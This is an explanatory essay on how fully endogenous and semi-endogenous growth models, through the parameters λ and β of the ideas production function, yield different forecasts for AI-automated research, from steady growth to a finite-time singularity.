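# Fully endogenous versus semi-endogenous growth models in forecasts of AI-automated research

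## How growth models turn research into progress

Endogenous growth theory explains technological progress as the result of deliberate research, whereas older models took a steady rate of progress as given. Each endogenous model contains an equation that relates the amount of research to the rate of progress, and economists have mostly written that equation in one of two ways. In *fully endogenous* models, a research workforce of constant size can keep technology growing at a constant rate indefinitely. In *semi-endogenous* models, the same workforce produces slightly slower growth each year, so lasting growth requires a workforce that keeps growing.

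Economists developed these growth models to explain economies in which people do the research. AI companies now use their own systems to speed up AI research, and forecasting where that leads requires a rule relating research to progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) both take this rule directly from economists. The forecaster's choice of which version to use can matter a great deal once software does the research.

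### Why growth depends on the number of researchers

The theory starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from anyone else's. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) illustrates this by comparing a computer with a spreadsheet program. Making a million workers more productive by giving each a computer requires building a million computers, but the code for the spreadsheet has to be written only once for all million to use it.

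*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) uses a hard disk maker to show how reusing a design affects production. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If it had also spent 20,000 hours on the design instead of 10,000, and the extra time had yielded a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, it would have doubled every input and tripled the storage it produced. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it arises entirely because the firm can reuse a design without paying for it again.

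If a country doubles both its population and its computers, nobody has more computing than before, but if it doubles its population and its useful ideas, everyone is better off, because each person can use all of the ideas. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of computers or factories per head. Researchers produce the ideas, so more researchers mean higher incomes for everyone.

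The two families of models disagree about whether a larger research workforce raises people's incomes by a fixed amount or permanently raises the rate at which their incomes grow. The second prediction is known as the *scale effect*.

### The ideas production function

The equation at issue is the *ideas production function*:

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

A is the *technology level*, the stock of usable ideas, measured by the productivity it gives. In a national economy, this is roughly how much people can produce with a given amount of labour and machines; in AI research, it is the quality or efficiency of the software. The growth rate of A is g, so g = 0.02 means technology improves by 2% a year. R is *research input*, the effective amount of research labour, human or AI, at work at a given time. The constant δ sets the overall pace and depends on the units used for R and A. The disagreements are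 about the two exponents.

The exponent λ measures *parallel returns*, or how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Most modellers choose a lower value because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Two laboratories seeking the same improvement may find it somewhat sooner than one would, but the second to find it has largely wasted its effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 3/4, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. With λ = 1/2, the multiple would be about 1.4. In principle, λ could also exceed 1 if researchers helped one another more than they got in one another's way, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

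The exponent β measures the *difficulty of new ideas*, or how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers produce, for example from 2% a year to 1%. If β = 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. If β = 0, the technology level drops out of the equation, since any number raised to the power zero is 1, and the same researchers sustain the same growth rate however advanced technology becomes.

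Tadepalli gives two examples of why β might be positive in AI research. Developers made easy gains by deleting duplicated text from the web pages they used to train their models, and by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. They can't make either improvement again. The size of β in a given field has to be measured, and Jones reports estimates ranging from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

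Readers who go to the original papers will often meet a different letter. Many economists write the equation for the absolute amount of new technology per year, Ȧ, where the version above gives the percentage:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^φ

Since g is Ȧ divided by A, the two versions are the same equation with φ = 1 − β, so φ values of 1, 0 and −2 correspond to β values of 0, 1 and 3. The φ version is easy to misread. A φ of 0.5 means that past discoveries help today's researchers, because a given team adds more technology per year in absolute terms than it would have earlier. But β is then also 0.5, so the team adds a smaller *percentage* than before, and the percentage is what matters for whether growth can continue at a steady rate.

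### The two values of β

Romer set β to zero. He reasoned that an engineer today gets more done than an equally schooled engineer a hundred years ago because today's engineer can draw on a century of solved problems. In his equation, each researcher's productivity grows in exact proportion to the stock of ideas. The ideas production function then simplifies to g = δR^λ (with λ = 1 in Romer's version), so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth indefinitely.

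The model's unbounded growth depends on that exact proportionality. Romer acknowledged this, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He defended the assumption by arguing that recent history offered no evidence of research opportunities running out, and that theory could not settle whether they eventually would.

Five years later, Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, challenged Romer's model with evidence. With β at zero, the model implies that growth should speed up whenever research employment rises. Jones observed that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially, while income per person in the United States grew by 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75% a year from 1929 to 1987. A companion paper, Jones (1995), *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to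 fit this record, in effect by making β positive. Other economists kept Romer's conclusion but removed the scale effect by assuming that a larger research workforce is spread over more products. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compares their models with the earlier ones.

A positive β changes what growth requires. As A rises, the term A^(−β) falls, and g can hold steady only if R^λ rises fast enough to make up for it. In growth rates, λ times the growth of research input has to equal β times the growth of technology. Rearranged:

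long-run g = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

If λ and β are both 1, technology can grow at 2% a year for as long as research input also grows at 2% a year. When humans do the research, that growth must eventually come from a growing population, since the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever. This dependence on population growth is why the model is called "semi-endogenous". Trammell and Korinek note that some economists reserve "endogenous" for models with φ = 1 (that is, β = 0), because every other version depends on population growth that the model does not explain.

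Any β above zero makes a model semi-endogenous. But a very small β would let a constant workforce sustain nearly constant growth for a long time, so over a decade or two the size of β can matter more than whether it is exactly zero.

### What is different about an AI researcher

Romer distinguished designs, which anyone can copy at trivial cost, from human skills such as the ability to add, which are tied to a person. That person can be in only one place at a time, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. The supply of human researchers therefore changes slowly. Jones puts the world total at fewer than 10 million, out of more than 7 billion people, and finds that research employment in the rich countries of the OECD grew by 2.8% a year between 2003 and 2018. Better education can raise the quality of researchers, but only up to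 a point, because lifespan limits how long anyone can spend in school.

An AI researcher is only partly rival. Its skill is software, which a company can copy as freely as any other file once it has paid to train the system. But its labour is still rival, because each copy needs computing hardware to run on, and chip time used by one copy is not available to another.

The number of AI researchers grows with the amount of hardware and the efficiency of the software. If developers can run each copy on half the computation, the same chips will run twice as many copies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes AI research labour as computing power times efficiency. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, which helps explain why growth economists find the case familiar. Both factors depend on funding. Davidson, Halperin and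 colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the technological feedback with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research.

So R, which for most of history depended on births and schooling, comes to depend on A. Better technology means more researchers, who produce better technology. The ideas production function can stay the same, but one of its inputs now responds to its output.

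The equation makes a questionable simplification by adding up research labour into a single number, as though enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, taken at face value, this means some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord makes a related point about models that treat A as efficiency. They describe an explosion of *labour*, with a growing number of copies at a given level of ability, whereas a real AI developer would also try to make each copy smarter.

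### Three kinds of growth path

When research input responds to technology, growth doesn't necessarily settle at a steady rate. The terms for the other paths it can take are easy to confuse, and the simplest way to tell the paths apart is by how long each successive doubling takes.

In *exponential* growth, every doubling takes the same time because the growth rate is constant. Money in an account with a fixed interest rate grows this way.

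In *hyperbolic* growth, also called explosive growth, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord retells an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems work on making computers faster and run on those computers themselves. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the AI researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, then a quarter. The infinite series of doublings adds up to four years, at which point the equations reach infinity, which mathematicians call a *singularity*.

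*Double-exponential* growth lies in between. The growth rate rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but doubling times don't shrink fast enough for growth to become infinite in a finite time. Ord gets this path by assuming that each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, for instance because they learn a little from one another's work.

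The table gives the years that pass before technology has doubled a given number of times, when the first doubling takes two years on every path. (The double-exponential column starts from a technology level of 2, since the timing on that path depends on the starting level.)

| Doublings completed | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
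| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.9 | just under 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 13.3 | just under 4 |

The last two columns look much alike for the first two or three doublings, so somebody living through the process would have trouble telling which one they were in. A rising growth rate is not enough to identify hyperbolic growth. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would accelerate forever, but the quantity would not reach infinity at any date.

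Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Some limit that the equations leave out would take effect first. The claim behind a hyperbolic model is only that it could describe part of the real path before then, perhaps including a very large rise in technology.

### Two thought experiments

Two hypothetical cases help compare the families of models. Both start with A and R equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.02, so technology initially grows at 2% a year whatever the values of λ and β. This rate is close to the long-run growth rate of income per person in the United States. The number of human researchers stays fixed, so any change in research input comes from AI.

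The *tenfold jump* scenario adds nine AI systems for every human researcher, all at once, and each system matches a human researcher. Research input rises from 1 to 10 and stays there, because nobody adds more hardware or uses software improvements to run more copies.

In the *feedback case*, AI systems do all the research from the start, and research input rises in proportion to technology, without a jump, so when A reaches 10, R does too. This is Ord's product of computing power and efficiency with computing power held constant, so software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. The same arithmetic applies to an economy whose output rises in proportion to its technology, if it spends a constant share of output on AI researchers and the price of running each one stays the same.

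## Copied researchers when ideas do not get harder to find

When β is zero, the ideas production function is g = δR^λ, so adding researchers raises the growth rate for as long as they keep working.

The early models that share this equation represent invention differently. In Romer's, an invention is a new product, and A counts the designs. In the models of Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1991) and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992), an invention improves an existing product, and A measures quality. If each improvement raises productivity by 10% and a given research workforce makes one every five years, growth is about 1.9% a year. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers cuts the time between improvements to two and a half years and raises growth to about 3.8%. Jones (1995) could therefore test all these models with a single equation.

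A β of zero requires past inventions to speed up research by just the right amount. *Horizontal Innovation in the Theory of Growth and Development* (Gancia and Zilibotti, 2005) sets out a simplified version of Romer's model in which designing one new product takes 1/(δA) units of research labour, where A is the stock of designs. When the stock doubles, the next design takes half as much labour. Wages double too, so a design costs the same as before and firms keep paying for new ones. Without the speed-up, the cost of a design would rise with wages until growth stopped.

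Romer also held the total supply of skilled labour constant, which is a reasonable simplification for people but a poor one for AI researchers, because a company can copy them.

### Ten times the researchers

In the tenfold jump, research input rises from 1 to 10, and with λ = 1 growth rises permanently from 2% a year to 20%. Each unit of research input, human or copied, contributes 2 percentage points. Technology then doubles every three and a half years instead of every 35. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, growth still rises permanently but by less, to about 11% with λ = 3/4 and about 6% with λ = 1/2.

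The hundredth doubling takes as long as the first, so this growth isn't an explosion, however fast it is. If the developer switched off the nine copies, growth would immediately fall back to 2%, but the economy would keep the technology it had gained.

Ord's general test for a singularity is whether the times taken by successive gains in A, continued to infinity, add up to a finite total. Here each doubling adds three and a half years, so the total is infinite.

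Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, find a similar permanent effect when machines take over only some research tasks. A one-off increase in the share of automated tasks raises the long-run growth rate when β is zero, but in their main case, where the remaining human tasks are essential, it leaves that rate unchanged when β is above zero.

The path changes if the developer keeps adding hardware. Suppose research input grows by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to technology. With λ = 1, the growth rate also rises by 3% a year (from 2% to 2.06% in the first year), and technology follows a double-exponential path. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, writes that growth rates "explode over time" once Romer's model includes a growing population, but they remain finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion. Growth is hyperbolic only in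 what they call a "Type II" explosion, where output becomes infinite at a finite date.

### When better technology adds researchers

In the feedback case, research input R equals the technology level A. With λ = 1 and β = 0, the growth rate is 0.02 × A, so it doubles whenever technology does. The table compares the technology level in this case with its level after the tenfold jump and its level under a human workforce that gets no help from AI.

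| Year | Humans only | Tenfold jump | Feedback case | Growth rate in feedback case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 148 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 2,981 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 8,103 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 18,034 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 22,026 | infinite | infinite |

The date of the singularity follows from how quickly the growth rate itself grows. Since g is proportional to A^λ, a 1% rise in A raises g by about λ%. Technology grows at rate g, so g grows at rate λg:

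dg/dt = λg²

Dividing both sides by −g² gives the change in the reciprocal, 1/g:

d(1/g)/dt = −λ

So 1/g falls by λ every year. If the starting growth rate is g0, then 1/g starts at 1/g0 and reaches zero, where g is infinite, after

T = 1/(λ g0) years

At 2% growth, 1/g starts at 50. With λ = 1, it falls by one a year, reaching 25 after 25 years, when growth is 4%, and zero after 50 years, when growth becomes infinite. With λ = 1/2, it takes 100 years to reach zero.

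Explosive growth can be slow for a long time. Technology in the feedback case stays below its level in the tenfold jump until about the last 20 hours of the 50 years. It becomes a hundred times better after 23 years in the tenfold jump, but only after 49.5 years in the feedback case. The initial growth rate may therefore matter more than an eventual singularity to anyone who cares about reaching a particular level of technology.

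AI software has a much higher initial growth rate than a national economy. Software that doubles in quality every year has a g0 of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the formula uses continuously compounded rates. T is about 1.4 years with λ = 1 and about 2.9 years with λ = 1/2.

Real software has, if anything, improved faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that algorithmic progress cut the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This gives a g0 of 0.94 and a T of about 13 months. These figures are not a forecast, because people did much of that research with a growing supply of computing power, and a reduction in training computation doesn't guarantee an equal reduction in the computation needed to run each copy.

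The later steps of such a path also become implausibly short. If software initially doubles yearly, the first doubling under feedback takes just under nine months, and the sixth takes eight days. Ord notes that a singularity requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, and eight days is little time to design, train and test a new model. The 17 months are best read as an upper limit on how long the equation can describe reality.

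Aghion and colleagues treat automated researchers as machines that an economy builds out of its savings, so better technology raises the number built each year, not the whole stock at once. This slows the feedback, but with β at zero, their equations still produce a singularity, reaching infinity at a finite date.

### Why there is no threshold

When β is zero, any positive feedback from technology to the research workforce is enough to make growth accelerate. These models imply an "immediate" explosion in the sense that the growth rate starts rising at once, even though the singularity may be decades away.

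Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration shows why. It depends on how much the yearly amount of new technology rises when the technology level rises by 1%, counting every route by which one affects the other. Growth accelerates if that rise is more than 1% and fades if it is less. When β is zero, the direct help that old ideas give to new ones already supplies exactly 1%, so any additional route raises the total above 1%. When β is above zero, the feedback must first make up for ideas getting harder to find.

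Suppose AI initially does 1% of the research, a fixed number of human researchers do the rest, the amount of AI research rises in proportion to technology, and λ is 1. At first, a 1% improvement in technology raises total research input by just 0.01%, but that is enough to lead to a singularity. If software starts by doubling every year, AI does half of all research after about 5.7 years, when the growth rate has roughly doubled, and the singularity comes one year later. If growth starts at 2% a year, the singularity takes more than 230 years to arrive.

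Even here, acceleration doesn't always lead to a singularity: if research input rose only with the logarithm of technology, growth would be double-exponential.

### The record of human researchers

Jones objected to a β of zero in 1995 because growth had not risen along with research employment. In his data, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany over the period, and it fell in France and Japan.

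With λ = 1, a fivefold rise in researchers should have produced a fivefold rise in growth. Duplicated effort can't explain the gap between this prediction and actual growth, because even with λ = 1/2 growth should have more than doubled. Keeping β at zero would require a λ close to zero, and then copying AI researchers would barely raise growth.

Computer chips give an equally awkward result. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. With β at zero and λ at 1, chip density would have been doubling about every six weeks by the end of the period, instead of every two years.

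*Paul Romer* cites older evidence on the other side. The economist Michael Kremer found that growth sped up over thousands of years as the world's population rose. But for most of that time, better technology also allowed more people to survive, so population was part of a feedback loop. With that loop, a modestly positive β can produce the same acceleration, so Kremer's finding doesn't establish that β is zero.

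Economists who model AI progress have mostly sided with Jones. Tadepalli calls a model in the style of Jones (1995) the standard choice in that literature.

### Using the model over a short span

β = 0 is still defensible as an approximation for AI software over a year or two. Romer argued that assumptions about technology far beyond today's level have little bearing on what drives growth now. β may also be small in computing. Jones estimates it at 0.2 for chips, which means that a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate from a given workforce by only 13%. In the feedback case with yearly doubling and λ = 1, a β of 0.2 rather than 0 delays the singularity from 1.4 years to 1.8. Uncertainty about λ alone can change the date by more than that.

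AI might also face a lower β than people do. Aghion and colleagues note that as knowledge accumulates, human researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier of their field, and that an AI able to absorb much more knowledge may not have this problem. But they add that AI "would not change what is in the pond", so if the easy discoveries have already been made, AI would also be left with the harder ones.

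The short-span defence is weaker for software, because the effect of β depends on how many times technology doubles, and software can double many times in a few years. Jones calculates that if β were 0.2, an economy growing at 2% would take 203 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1%. If both growth rates were 50 times higher, and so closer to those of software, it would take four years. Over the 700-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues report, a β of 0.2 would have cut the growth produced by a constant workforce by a factor of 3.7. If AI software resembles chips, the approximation is good for one or two doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace.

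## Copied researchers when ideas get harder to find

When β is above zero, extra researchers still speed up progress, but faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. How long the speed-up lasts depends on whether the workforce keeps growing. In the simplest case, the size of the AI workforce depends only on how many chips people build. This case leaves out workforce growth caused by the AI researchers' own discoveries, a feedback that can make growth explosive.

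### The growth rate a workforce can sustain

Technology can grow at a steady rate g only if λ times the growth rate of research input, n, equals βg. When the two differ, g itself rises or falls, at a proportional rate of

(1/g) dg/dt = λn − βg

When g is high, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows. When g is low, growth picks up. It settles where the two terms cancel:

g = (λ/β) × n = r × n

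The ratio r = λ/β measures the *returns to research*, or how many times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With λ = 1 and β = 3, r is one third, so the research workforce must grow at 6% a year for technology to keep growing at 2% a year.

In this formula, long-run growth depends on n, the growth rate of the research workforce, and not on the workforce's size. Ten million researchers and ten billion researchers sustain the same growth rate if both workforces grow at 6% a year, although the larger one will have reached a much higher level of technology. Growth in the research workforce has slowed in some rich countries. Jones reports that research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. If this 38% slowdown proved permanent and applied to all the research that the economy draws on, long-run growth would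 fall by the same proportion.

Jones also considers a shrinking workforce, which could eventually happen if fertility stays below replacement level. Technology then approaches a ceiling. If growth starts at 2% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the ceiling is 1.9 times the starting level with λ = 1 and β = 3. Setting β to zero raises the ceiling to 7.4 times the starting level but does not remove it. With a constant workforce and β = 3, growth keeps slowing but technology has no ceiling, so even AI systems that only replaced retiring researchers would make a large difference in the very long run.

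### Ten times the researchers

With λ = 1 and β = 3, the tenfold jump raises growth from 2% to 20% at first, just as it does when β is zero. Research input then stays at 10, and the amount of technology added per year is

dA/dt = gA = 0.2 A^(−3) × A = 0.2 A^(−2)

Multiplying both sides by A² and integrating from the starting level of 1 gives (A³ − 1)/3 = 0.2t, or

A³ = 1 + 0.6t

The growth rate is 0.2/A³. After 15 years A³ is 10, so technology is 2.15 times its starting level and growth is back at 2%.

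| Year | Technology, humans only | Technology after tenfold jump | Growth rate after tenfold jump | Technology after tenfold jump if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.17 | 12.5% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 5% | 2.7 |
| 15 | 1.24 | 2.15 | 2% | 20 |
| 50 | 1.59 | 3.14 | 0.6% | 22,026 |

The growth rate falls by more than a third within a year. By year 15 it is down to 2%, which is what the original workforce produced at the outset with a tenth as many researchers, and it keeps falling after that. Most of the growth still comes from the copies, though. If the developer switched them off in year 15, growth would drop to 0.2%.

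Jones's general solution to the equation helps explain this result: the level of technology depends only on the total research done so far, adjusted for duplicated effort. A human workforce of constant size would also raise technology to 2.15 times its starting level, but it would take 150 years. Ten times as many researchers would reach the same levels of technology ten times as fast, or only about three times as fast if λ = 1/2.

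### Level effects and growth effects

The humans-only column shows growth fading because the thought experiment holds the number of humans fixed. Suppose instead that research input was already growing at 6% a year, enough to sustain 2% growth, then increased tenfold overnight and kept growing at 6%. Growth would again jump to 20%, fall halfway back to 2% in about 19 months, and then approach 2% without going below it. In the long run, technology would be about 2.15 times as advanced as it would have been without the jump, but it would grow no faster.

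Economists call this a *level effect*. A *growth effect* is a permanent change in the growth rate. The tenfold jump in researchers has a growth effect when β is zero. When β is above zero, any one-off increase in researchers has only a level effect, and a tenfold increase eventually multiplies technology by 10^r.

That multiple depends heavily on r. If r is one third, the multiple is 2.15. Trammell and Korinek put r at about 5 for semiconductors, assuming the industry got no help from advances elsewhere. At that value, the multiple is 10^5, or 100,000. An improvement that large would take a long time to arrive, but it would still be a level effect.

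Level effects can also last for generations. Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in American incomes since the 1950s to population growth, the only source in his model that can continue indefinitely. A rising share of people working in research contributed about 0.7 points, more schooling 0.5, better use of talent and other resources 0.3, and a rise in the share of people with jobs 0.2. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes a value of one third for the overall returns to scale. If it is roughly right, most of the growth in American incomes over about 70 years has come from sources that cannot continue indefinitely.

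An AI-driven boom would probably fade faster because technology would advance faster. In Jones's calculations with β = 3, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to a long-run rate of 1%, compared with the 19 months above.

### A workforce that grows with the stock of chips

AI developers would have little reason to stop after a single jump in the number of copied researchers. They could keep adding more for as long as chipmakers kept supplying hardware, and that supply has been growing much faster than any human workforce.

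Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. The chips' capacity had doubled roughly every ten months over the previous six years. The estimate assumes that AI software is as capable as a human brain and uses computation as efficiently. The figure for the brain, 10^15 computations per second, comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith.

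Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power available for AI, gives more recent figures in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with perhaps 16 million of them running. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so on Carlsmith's figure each one could host one virtual researcher. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips make up a little over 60% of the total, which could host about 12 million researchers, close to Trammell and Korinek's number.

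Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. The size of the workforce depends on the whole stock of chips, not just new sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. The stock's growth rate seems to be nearing that of sales. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported 2.6-fold growth for the latest year.

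The long-run formula converts these trends into growth rates. With r near 0.32, which fits the American economy as a whole, research input has to double about three times for technology to double once. If research input doubles every ten months, technology doubles every 31 months, which is growth of about 27% a year. At the 2.6-fold pace, growth would be about 31%. Either rate is more than ten times the historical norm, but neither leads to a singularity, because the growth rate levels off. A forecaster can therefore expect growth this fast even while believing that ideas are getting much harder to find.

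The 27% figure assumes that AI does all the research in every field that matters to the economy. The figure of 10 million virtual researchers measures hardware, and those researchers would exist only if somebody wrote software that could do everything human researchers do. If some essential tasks still needed people, total research input would grow more slowly than the stock of chips.

Growth also takes time to reach 27%. If AI takes over all research with a workforce that initially matches the human one, growth starts at 2%. With λ = 1, it reaches half its long-run rate after about three years and nine tenths after a little under six. With λ = 1/2 and the same r, reaching each level takes twice as long. The table shows the λ = 1 case, assuming the stock of chips grows for six years and then stops.

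| Year | Research input | Growth rate | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 13% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 147 | 25% | 2.2 |
| 7 | 147 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 147 | 6% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 147 | 2% | 4.9 |

The growth rate rises twelvefold in the first six years, but most of the rise is a one-time adjustment to a faster-growing workforce. Someone living through those years might reasonably mistake it for explosive growth. Once the workforce stops growing, the growth rate nearly halves within a year.

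Six more years of hardware growth at the current pace would be very expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. A dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so spending has to rise by about 68% a year for the total computing power of new chips to grow 2.5-fold annually. After six years, annual spending would be 22 times as high, or about a fifth of today's world output. The world could hardly afford that unless the economy had grown a great deal by then. Trammell and Korinek see room for a large expansion, because information-processing equipment accounted for less than 2% of American output in 2024. They add that the number of people available to build chips would limit growth in the very long run, as long as production still needed human labour.

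Mistakes about the number of virtual researchers matter less than mistakes about how fast that number grows. If matching a brain took ten times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, the same chips would run a tenth as many researchers. If the number of researchers doubled every ten months, it would make up the difference in 33 months, and the long-run growth rate wouldn't change. The same holds if developers give only a tenth of the chips to research and rent the rest to customers.

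A research share that kept falling would be a bigger problem, because the workforce would then grow more slowly than the stock of chips. Customers could well outbid researchers for computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts growth in the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size at about 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text AI systems process for users has been growing about tenfold. But growth in raw computing power may understate how fast the workforce could grow, since running AI agents on long tasks also depends on the speed of a chip's memory. By Epoch AI's November estimate, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that pace lasted, the formula would give growth of almost 50% a year.

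### How a temporary boom could have permanent effects

Trammell and Korinek argue that even a temporary research boom could raise growth permanently, by bringing forward the day when machines can do all the work of production as well as research.

At present, a factory owner who keeps adding machines without adding workers soon gains little from each new one. If machines could do the workers' jobs, they could also build more machines, and output would grow exponentially even if technology did not improve. Natural resources would limit this growth, but perhaps only loosely. In a version of the model where resources earn 5% of income, productivity growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year once machines do all the work. With capital earning a third of income, as it does today, the same productivity growth supports output growth of only about 1.5% a year.

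A level effect can cause this because automation depends partly on the level of technology. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, engineers already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but it costs more than it's worth. Better technology raises wages while the cost of the robot stays the same, so the robot eventually becomes cheaper than human workers. A temporary boom gets the economy to that point sooner, and firms don't go back to human workers when the boom ends.

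How much sooner depends on how advanced technology has to be, which nobody knows. If twice today's level were enough, technology would reach it in under six years on the path in the table, compared with 35 years at a steady 2% growth rate. If five times today's level were needed, technology would reach it in about year 21, after the boom had ended but still some 60 years earlier than at 2% growth.

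Both calculations use a single quantity for technology, which implies that a general research boom improves robots as much as anything else. But ideas get harder to find at very different rates across fields, and cheap virtual researchers might do more for software and chip design than for machines that can lay bricks or care for patients. In that case, technology could double on average while production still depended on people, and growth would fall back once the stock of chips stopped growing.

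## When the feedback from AI to AI research becomes explosive

Better software can keep adding AI researchers even after the stock of chips stops growing, and higher output can pay for more chips. When ideas get harder to find, growth explodes only if this feedback more than offsets the rising difficulty. The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the economy takes part in it.

### Software that runs more researchers

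In the feedback case, research input equals the technology level. Putting A in place of R turns the ideas production function into

g = δ A^λ × A^(−β) = δ A^(λ−β)

Better technology now has two opposite effects on growth. It adds researchers, with strength λ, and uses up the easier ideas, with strength β. As technology advances, growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1 because the two effects cancel, and fades if r is below 1. When β is zero, r is infinite, so models in which ideas do not get harder to find have no threshold.

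Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the threshold with a numerical example. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is reinvested as new input. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input has doubled to 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units, so output must also have doubled, to 40, to keep growth at 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80 instead, 8 units are reinvested and input grows by 2%. The number of times output doubles for each doubling of input is called r, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

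The date of a singularity follows in the same way as when β is zero, except that a 1% rise in A now changes the growth rate by about (λ−β)% instead of λ%:

d(1/g)/dt = −(λ−β)

If r is above 1, 1/g falls by λ−β every year and reaches zero after

T = 1/((λ−β) g0) years

Aghion and colleagues derive this date for the case where λ is 1. If growth starts at 2% a year, 1/g starts at 50. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, 1/g falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero after 100 years. With β = 3, 1/g rises by 2 a year, so after 25 years it is 100 and growth has halved to 1%.

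| Year | Technology, β = 3 (r = 1/3) | Growth rate | Technology, β = 1 (r = 1) | Technology, β = 0.5 (r = 2) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1% | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 1.73 | 0.67% | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 2 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 2.14 | 0.43% | 6 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 2.23 | 0.4% | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.4% | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

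The feedback still helps when r is one third, but it is far too weak to keep growth steady. After 50 years, technology is 1.73 times its starting level, compared with 1.59 times under a human workforce of constant size.

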